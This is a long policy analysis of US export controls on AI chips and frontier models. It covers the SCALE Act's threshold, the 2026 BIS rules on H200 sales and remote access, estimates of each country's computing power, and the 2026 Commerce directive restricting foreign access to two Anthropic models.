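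Under the SCALE Act, only chips that a company of concern designs and a factory in China fabricates can set the limit. The old test would also have counted a Chinese design made in Taiwan, because China could obtain it. The SCALE Act excludes it because the United States and its partners may be able to cut off that supply. The bill does not specify how to treat a processor made in China that uses foreign memory.

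An applicant whose chip stays within the limit would also have to certify that American customers would face no delays and that the buyer is not military. An independent American laboratory would have to test every shipment. Sales would also be subject to a version of the 50% cap that BIS has applied since January 2026, measured in TPP.

The bill has made no visible progress. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors, and PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* (2026) still shows it in committee. Congress has shown more interest in three other chip bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had put the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act into its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher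 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to keep them in the final version. The SCALE Act is not among them, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

### An example with an invented chip

If the rival's best chip has a TPP of 12,000 and meets 30% of the rival's demand, the limit is 13,200. Commerce would then refuse Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of 15,832. The rival would have to mass-produce a chip with a TPP of about 14,400 before the H200 fell within the limit.

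Suppose the same chip meets only 20% of demand. No chip qualifies, so Commerce refuses everything, including the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is about a fifth of the rival chip's. The same thing happens if the rival makes five different chips that each meet 20% of demand. Together they could meet all of its demand, but none would qualify because the bill applies the 25% requirement to each item separately.

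The bill does not specify whether the 110% limit applies to each measure or to a combination of them, whereas the 5% test applies expressly to "each metric". The table compares three Nvidia chips with the invented chip, assuming it also has a memory bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP, as a share of the rival's | Memory bandwidth, as a share of the rival's | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
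| H20 | 20% | 125% | 72% |
| H100 | 132% | 105% | 118% |
| H200 | 132% | 150% | 141% |

If the limit applies to each measure, Commerce has to refuse all three. If it applies to the average, the H20 passes easily, even though its memory bandwidth makes it very useful for running trained models. Commerce could therefore allow or block the H20 by choosing the formula.

It may be unclear which of the rival's chips is the "most capable". Huawei is developing one version of its next chip for training and another for running models, as 田 reports in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」*. If Commerce took the highest processing power from one and the highest bandwidth from the other, it could permit an American chip more capable than either.

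### Estimates of Huawei's output

The 25% requirement depends on estimates of one chip model's output and of total demand from all companies of concern. If Huawei makes 200,000 of one model each year, the model qualifies only if total demand is 800,000 or less. But in December 2025, White House officials were reportedly relying on estimates that Huawei's capacity for its Ascend 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026. If that means 3 million, the chip would qualify even if demand were 12 million. The estimates are for different years, but growth could explain the difference only if output rose more than tenfold.

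Some of the confusion may come from chips made outside China. Moolenaar's December letter cites the analysis company TechInsights, which found that key parts of the 910C came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C by itself at scale, or even at all. He pointed out that Huawei's next design, the 910D, was a step backward.

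More recent evidence suggests that Huawei has grown but still cannot meet demand. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers have deployed more than 1,000 large systems built from 910C chips. If each contains 384 chips, as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does, that is more than 384,000 chips, though it is unclear how many were made in China. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Huawei executive says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but that the company lacks the capacity to supply the whole country. According to Inc. Russia, Huawei has also raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage.

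Market share is a poor substitute for the figure the bill requires. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to have 86% of the domestic AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. But a company can have a large share of a market because its foreign competitors have left, while many customers go without chips. Commerce would have to estimate how many chips those customers would have bought, and at what price.

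Officials may also disagree about what to compare. The White House compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's NVL72 and found they performed equally well. Moolenaar replied that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips. His bill doesn't fully settle this dispute, because it defines AI hardware to include computers and electronic assemblies as well as chips. An exporter could argue that the whole Huawei system is the rival's most capable item. A limit of 110% of its performance would then allow the export of any single American chip.

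The ban on lowering the limit makes an overestimate hard to correct. If Commerce based the limit on the 910C and later learned that the chip's parts came from Taiwan, it would still need to identify a specific security threat before lowering the limit, and an intelligence error might not count as one.

### What the rival may show or hide

The rival can change the limit by influencing these estimates. If it wants American chips, it can display its best product and concentrate production on one model until that model passes 25%. If it wants to protect its own chipmakers, it can understate their output so that the United States refuses every sale. Beijing could ban imports itself, but an American refusal would let it avoid blame from Chinese AI companies that want the chips.

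Huawei has announced its next chips up to three years ahead. These announcements may not be an effort to raise the limit, since Huawei has ordinary commercial reasons to reassure customers and began publishing such plans before Moolenaar introduced his bill. It has also played down its products. In June 2025 Chinese state media quoted its chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements, according to a Reuters report cited in Moolenaar's December letter.

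American officials can check a chip's performance by obtaining one and testing it, but production volume is much harder to verify. In the etching machine case, Chinese companies let American officials visit, but it's hard to imagine Huawei's suppliers doing the same today.

### Whether the 10% steps add up

The extra 10% could in theory compound. Suppose the imports allowed under the rule help the rival improve its own chip by 10% a year. The limit would start at 13,200, rise to 14,520 in the second year, and reach 15,972 in the third, which is high enough to allow the H200, a chip the rule originally excluded.

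This risk seems fairly small. At 10% a year, the limit takes more than seven years to double, while the performance of AI hardware has been doubling about every two. The risk also depends on the imports helping the rival manufacture better chips. Engineers can learn from a foreign design, but they still need the equipment to make it, which separate American controls restrict.

The rival's own progress matters much more. Huawei says its Ascend 960, due in early 2027, will double the performance of the previous generation, and the company plans similar gains in 2028 and 2029. If the hypothetical chip improved from 12,000 to 24,000 in a year and its maker produced it in volume, the limit would rise to 26,400, above the 21,000 ceiling in BIS's January 2026 rule. The sponsor would probably accept this, since the rival would already have a comparable chip, but it would be a large relaxation based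 on one year's intelligence.

### The sponsor's case and the objections

Moolenaar presents the bill as a way to replace political decisions with objective measures. He argues that American companies could keep competing for Chinese customers without selling China anything that would let it leap ahead. A published limit would also be easier to plan around than the reversals over the H20 were. When Commerce restricted remote access in November 2026, he said in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips were "simply not for sale" to China.

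Sellers object that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that Chinese products can now do much of what Nvidia's do, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls the danger of giving Huawei a protected home market the strongest argument against the hawks. Huang was not talking about the SCALE Act in particular, but his argument applies to it. One of the bill's stated aims is to crowd out Chinese chipmakers with American hardware, yet every chip those companies make leaves less of the 5% for American sales.

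A chip that is only 10% better may not keep Chinese customers dependent on American suppliers either. The Huawei executive admitted Chinese chips were less powerful but said their supply was guaranteed. Even the H200, which is much better, accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter when shipments to China began, and Nvidia has since stopped selling it there. While Huawei is short of chips, Chinese customers could still buy American ones if Beijing allowed it, but the shortage would be a stronger reason to do so than the extra 10%.

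Supporters of stricter denial draw the opposite conclusion from the shortage. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs the three bills in the defence package, summed up part of their purpose as "Don't send chips to China". If Huawei can't make enough chips, an American chip that only matches Huawei's still gives China computing power it would otherwise lack. Moolenaar himself wrote in December 2025 that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of each chip.

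On present evidence, this objection seems stronger than the sellers'. Matching the rival's best chip limits erosion only when the rival can make as many chips as it wants, and Huawei can't yet do that. If Huawei ever can, the case for a rolling threshold will be much stronger, but American companies will gain less from it because their customers will already have a reliable domestic supplier.

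## Limits on total computing power and their effect on the gap

A limit on the power of each chip does not limit how much computing power a rival can buy, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. A cluster of 32,000 Nvidia H100s could perform 10²⁶ training operations in about three months. Matching its total processing performance would take 214,000 of the weaker H20s. The larger cluster would cost more, use more electricity and lose more time passing data between chips. If those delays wasted a quarter of its performance, the developer would need about 285,000 H20s, which would still be possible for a company with enough money and electricity.

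Pooling weak chips is easier when a company runs a finished model for many users, because each small group of chips can hold its own copy and serve its own users without exchanging data with the other groups.

The SCALE Act's 5% test would cap China's total computing power, but no American rule now in force does. Two rules from 2026 limit parts of it, one covering the chips China imports and the other covering the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

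### How much lead a computing advantage gives

In *United States vs China*, Heffernan (2026) reports an IFP estimate that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months if Chinese laboratories did not distill American models.

Epoch AI's figures on the pace of progress lead to about the same number. Growth of roughly 4.5-fold a year in the largest models' compute, combined with a halving every eight months in the compute needed for a given result, gives a leading developer about 12.7 times as much effective compute each year. If a state has *R* times its rival's training compute and both use the same methods, then:

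lead in months = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(12.7)

| Leader's training compute, relative to the rival's | Implied lead |
|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months |
| 8 times | 10 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months |
| 2 times | 3 months |
| Equal | None |

Each halving of the ratio shortens the leader's lead by a little over three months, wherever the ratio starts. The formula is rough because it assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to training and that past trends continue. It also covers only how good each side's best model is. If a conflict depended on how many copies of a model each side could run, a 2-to-1 advantage in computing power would matter much more than a three-month lead in model quality.

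### The terms of the January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule makes a chip eligible for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and its exports to China and Macau are no more than 50% of its US sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures both exports and US sales in TPP, which gives the same result as counting chips if every unit has the same specification.

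The comparison covers all US shipments from the product's first commercial sale to the date of the application. An exporter could therefore sell China, in a few months, half of what American customers bought over several years. The condition also seems to rule out chips designed only for China, such as Nvidia's H20, because they have no American sales and their export limit would be zero.

The rule's stated aim is only to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. It would meet that aim even if China had as much computing power as the United States, in which case the formula above would give no lead. Even if the 50% condition applied to all computing power, it would preserve a lead of only about three months.

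The exporter must certify several other things:

- The sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- No military user will receive the chips or use them remotely.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, it will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
- An independent American laboratory will check each shipment, though it may test a sample.

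Some of these promises are hard to believe. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the H200 uses the same manufacturing process and packaging as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The manufacturer, TSMC, had said that its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand, so Nvidia probably could not make more H200s for China without making fewer chips for someone else. CNAS also doubts that companies such as Alibaba would screen their customers for the US government against Beijing's wishes, especially since Chinese law requires firms to assist the military.

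### Why a cap on each product is not a cap on the total

CNAS estimated how many H200s the 50% condition would allow. It started from an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and judged that two million were H200s. It then assumed that American customers had bought 85% of them:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

AMD's MI325X would raise the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. The 85% figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because CNAS inferred it from the American share of computing power outside China, not from sales records. If the true figure were 70%, the H200 allowance would be 700,000. Nvidia knows the true figure and has to report it to BIS.

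The allowance also depends on how many products officials approve. CNAS assumed that they would license only the H200 and MI325X, which are subject to a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States for testing. If officials also licensed the H100 and every other eligible chip, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s without exceeding the 50% limit on any product. BIS could add newer chips later, each with its own allowance.

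The condition also leaves out everything that China doesn't import under licence. Suppose American customers own one million each of two equally powerful chips and nothing else. China could buy 500,000 of each. If it made another 1.2 million comparable chips itself, it would have 2.2 million to America's two million, and every exporter would still have complied. China is far from that point because American customers now mostly buy Blackwell chips, which the rule does not let China buy. Those purchases keep increasing the American total while the H200 allowance stays almost fixed.

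A full allowance would still have been a large transfer. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, with a wide margin of error, so imports of 890,000 would have more than tripled the year's supply. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that China's total processing power would rise more than 250% above its projected 2026 level. If Chinese developers had 3.5 times as much compute for training, the American lead would shrink by about six months under the formula. That estimate is probably too high, because companies would use many of the chips to run models rather than train them.

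The erosion would also fade if the sales were not repeated. CNAS estimates that American computing power grows about threefold a year. If China's own supply also tripled each year, the six months would shrink to about three after one year and to one after two. But China's own supply may well grow more slowly, and the imported chips would then matter for longer. CNAS also notes that the administration can change the 50% condition or approve sales above it at any time.

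### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies have also used advanced American chips without importing them. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the AI developer Anthropic, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on export-controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

BIS released a rule on this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the National Law Review (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, a company headquartered in China access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum of the chips' TPP). The same applies to companies from Macau and a group of other countries that includes Russia and Iran, and to their foreign subsidiaries. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so at most 757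 of them fit within the limit.

The threshold is low for training. At 40% of their maximum speed, 758 H200s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is also absolute, since it does not depend on how much computing power the United States or China has. As chips improve, it equals fewer of them, and it is already equivalent to only about 200 of Nvidia's GB300s.

Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that operate as a single pool. The rule also covers an intermediary that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. A data centre that lawfully acquired its chips needs permission if it later starts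 renting too many of them to a Chinese company, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

This limit still doesn't cap China's total computing power. A company could rent 700 H200s from each of 40 unconnected data centres, for a total of 28,000. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, but it could run a finished model for its customers. The rule also sets no ceiling on what BIS may license, and officials will review applications case by case.

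The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing that it needed the legislation. BIS now presents the control as an extension of existing rules on hardware, and even maintains that those rules always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power.

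Renting abroad was probably a much larger channel than licensed sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, an annual rate of under $10 billion. Part of the forecast loss may reflect the rule's other provisions, such as new licence requirements for Malaysia and several other countries. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no loss of revenue because the company had a backlog of orders for its newest chips. If she is right, American chipmakers did not need Chinese demand to pay for their research in 2026.

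### What happened to the H200 sales

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China. On 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May, about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but had received none. In July, another official said that shipments had begun but were very few.

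Meanwhile, the department was approving many licences. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, and the department approved 879,000. More than 30% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links.

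| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Exporters sought permission to ship | 3,400,000 |
| CNAS estimate of the 50% allowance | About 890,000 (H200 equivalents) |
| Commerce Department approved | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| Several large Chinese internet companies obtained | About 10,000 each |

The approvals came very close to CNAS's estimate of the allowance. That may be a coincidence, or officials may have approved sales until the allowance ran out. If so, the 50% condition limited licences rather than the per-chip limit, which every chip in the applications met.

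Beijing's decisions affected how many chips arrived far more than the condition did. In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". By July, it had reportedly let some companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, buy them openly to relieve a shortage of computing power (FDD, 2026). But it did not approve large-scale imports. As a result, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

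Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before, in a scandal that drew attention to the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter to October covers all licensed Hopper products (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price, so Nvidia had probably not counted most of them as sales.

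These events provide little evidence of how well a 50% cap protects a lead, because Beijing stopped most of the chips before the cap could limit them. But they show that a rival may reject a transfer the exporter's officials approved, so the licensed quantity is a poor estimate of how much the lead will shrink.

None of these figures include diverted chips. Smugglers have shipped restricted chips through third countries and front companies, and according to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. That is about as much as Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes the problem mainly to the authorities' inability to track large numbers of chips. A cap that counts only licensed exports will understate how many chips the rival has, and officials need some estimate of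 smuggling to correct for this.

### Each country's share of computing power

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, though published estimates of its share measure different things. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage* reports Epoch AI's estimates of where new hardware went.

| Source | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by Banyan Hill | New computing power, 2022 to June 2026 | About 72% | Under 10% |
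| CNAS, from Epoch AI data | Computing power in early 2025 | 74% | About 14% |
| American Action Forum | Computing power by the chip designer's nationality, late 2025 | 96% | A small share |

The 96% figure is the least useful for judging a lead, because it counts an Nvidia chip in Beijing as American. The other two figures classify chips by location, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. China's share therefore understates how much computing power Chinese companies use.

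The American share of new computing power was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average.

Chinese production is unlikely to close this gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These percentages rest on generous assumptions about Huawei's output, including two million chips in 2026. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, providing less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The lower chip count and the inclusion of Google and Amazon, which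 also design their own chips, account for most of the difference between the two estimates.

### Whether the controls preserved the lead

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that three years of escalating restrictions failed to open a lasting gap, and that the gap narrowed instead. They describe the leading Chinese models as at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They also cite data from OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. They think the controls may have sped up China's progress by forcing it to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry.

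The usage figures are weak evidence about capability, since customers may choose a model because it is cheap or they can run it themselves. Whether the gap narrowed also depends on the test and the starting date, and CAISI's charts show the American lead growing. But the main problem is that the gap can narrow even while controls are holding Chinese laboratories back, since they might have caught up completely if they had had unlimited chips.

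Anthropic calls export controls "incredibly successful" and says that without them China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. It attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation. Anthropic believes that closing these routes might give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Its best evidence comes from Chinese executives, who have named the shortage of chips as a main constraint and blamed export controls for it. They have less reason than American officials to exaggerate the controls' success, although complaining about a shortage may help them get support from Beijing.

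Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring contradictory evidence. Anthropic's argument is hard to refute because the company could cite a large gap as evidence that the controls work and a small one as evidence that China evaded them. If evasion was as widespread as Anthropic believes, the controls as enforced may have had only a modest effect on Chinese models. Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month gap assumes stricter controls, so it could be correct even if Graylin and Rosenwasser are right about the record so far.

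The evidence that the controls affected computing power is better. The American share rose while they were in force, and exporters' requests to ship 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more than they could get. David Feith of the Hudson Institute attributes much of the growing gap between the two countries' best chips to American and allied controls.

Lack of money is another possible cause of the gap. Brookings attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Heffernan reports that the largest American technology companies were expected to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for the largest Chinese ones. That ratio of 7.5 to 1 is close to the ratio of new computing power since 2022. At $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips requested would cost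 $102 billion, the Chinese companies' entire budget for the year, so some of those requests were probably unrealistic. But Chinese companies might have invested more if they had been able to buy the best chips. The similar ratios do not show that money was the main cause, but they make it hard to attribute the whole gap to export controls.

The controls may also have strengthened Chinese chipmakers. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, accepts that the controls delayed projects and forced companies to use worse technology. But he argues that they will probably produce a stronger competitor in the long term, because they convinced Beijing to pursue self-sufficiency and gave Huawei a protected market. Anthropic replies that China began its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that its chipmakers remain stuck without foreign equipment. Huawei's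 small share of total output supports Anthropic's view for now, but Castro's argument is about a longer period. Beijing's reluctance to admit H200s during a shortage suggests that it is willing to accept slower AI progress to build up its own chip industry.

Chip controls have probably kept the American lead somewhat larger than it would otherwise have been, though nobody has measured the size of the effect. More computing power generally produces better models, and the controls, together with China's smaller budgets, have left Chinese companies short of it. Distillation, which chip controls can't directly prevent, may explain why a large advantage in computing power can coexist with a small gap between models. In Heffernan's account, IFP estimates that computing power alone would give the United States a lead of 13 months, but that distillation cuts this roughly in half, to about 6.5 months.

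### The comparison that would settle the dispute

Measuring what the controls achieved requires comparing today's gap with the gap that would exist if Chinese companies had been free to buy American chips since 2022, with the same budgets, researchers and access to American models. Nobody can observe that second gap, but researchers could estimate it more accurately than they have.

Researchers could compare Chinese laboratories with each other. Some bought large stocks of chips before the controls or rented them abroad, while others had to rely on Huawei. If the first group's models improved faster, after allowing for differences in spending and talent, the difference would indicate how much chips matter. Researchers would need to know how many chips each laboratory used and where, which the companies have good reason to hide. Strong laboratories may also be better at obtaining chips, which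 would make chips seem to matter more than they do.

The other approach is to watch what happens after a sudden change in supply. The H200 episode is little help because so few chips arrived. The November 2026 rule is more promising, since data centres already renting to Chinese companies above the threshold need licences by about 17 February 2027. If BIS refuses most of these licences, some Chinese developers will lose much of their computing power within a few months. On Anthropic's account, their models should then fall further behind American ones over the following year, whereas if Graylin and Rosenwasser are right, the gap should change little or Chinese developers should adapt quickly.

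Estimates of the gap are uncertain by at least two months in either direction, so only a large change would stand out. Analysts would also need to check whether distillation had become harder at the same time. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group expects American policy to fall between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls. In that case, Chinese companies would probably lose only some of their rented chips, and the effect might be too small to detect.

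## Restricting models and access to them

Limits on computing power slow a rival in training its own models, but they don't stop it from obtaining or using finished American ones. The US government has tried to control those models in two ways. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of model weights and included a comparative threshold, but officials never enforced the rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who could use two models, without stating a threshold.

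### A limit that open releases could raise

The AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the classification covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations, counting later training such as fine-tuning. BIS did not think any model met the criteria yet but expected some to soon.

Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for firms based in a few allied countries. For most other destinations, officials would have refused licences by default. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule also applied to models trained in foreign data centres whose chips fall under American export controls.

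The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the strongest open-weight model, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that this held even above 10²⁶ operations. The two provisions together amount to:

licence limit = the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the training compute of the strongest open-weight model

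Suppose American developers have three closed models, trained with 2, 3 and 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the strongest open-weight model used 5 × 10²⁵. All three closed models need licences. A company in China, France or anywhere else then publishes the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The limit rises to that figure at once, so 4E091 no longer covers the first two models, whoever the buyer is. The limit can't come back down, because nobody can recall published weights.

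The clause follows the reasoning behind the foreign-availability test, that refusing a rival what it can already get denies it very little. Its weakness is that it compares models by training compute, even though training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, an open model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations using methods 16 months old is only about as good as one trained with 10²⁶ today. The clause would still have exempted a new closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, which would be well ahead of anything the rival could download. Conversely, a very efficient open model might match a controlled closed model without exempting it, because the open model used less compute.

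An American company could also have exploited the clause by publishing a large, outdated model to free a newer and better one that had used slightly less compute. Officials would often have had to take a foreign developer's word for how much compute its open model had used.

None of this was applied in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to National Law Review, Commerce only issued a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule, and 4E091 stayed in the regulations. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until its November 2026 regulation on remote access to chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as writing that the old rule "has never been enforced".

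### The June 2026 directive

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

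On 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. The requirement came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

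Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive applied to foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American users, whom the directive did not restrict.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, whose central provision is quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex. The letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to a Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown, but it did not mention Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would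 return worldwide the next day, with an additional filter, and that some American organisations already had Mythos 5 back. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

The government only partly explained its reasons. It formally cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate trigger was apparently a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. But CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the cause as hotly disputed and mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company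 without White House permission.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he cited CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter as they would a licence application, and that the law did not require them to.

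The letter had few elements of a comparative rule. It applied to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies, and set no published measure, margin or reference point. Anthropic therefore had to negotiate to find out what change would be enough to lift the order.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and BIS's regulations let the bureau tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown saw some factual basis for that concern, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but found no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person in the world.

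The more basic objection is that a customer who queries a model never receives it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its rules if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under BIS's 2016 guidance, potential access to a technology does not by itself count as its release.

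The government's best reply is probably that access does give away some of the technology, because a customer can use a model's answers to train another model. The essay's counterexample is that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

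In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Representative Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

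Whether hosted access is an export matters for any future threshold. If it is not, Commerce can set a limit for weights but would probably need a new law to set one for access. If it is, BIS could publish a technical standard for the models that concern it. Mayer Brown suggests using BIS's existing temporary classification for emerging items, which would at least let developers see where the limit was.

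### Anthropic's comparative defence

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing in its first statement that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the report had shown. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

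If those results are right, withholding Fable 5 because of that report denied a rival nothing, since a Chinese model could do the same work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

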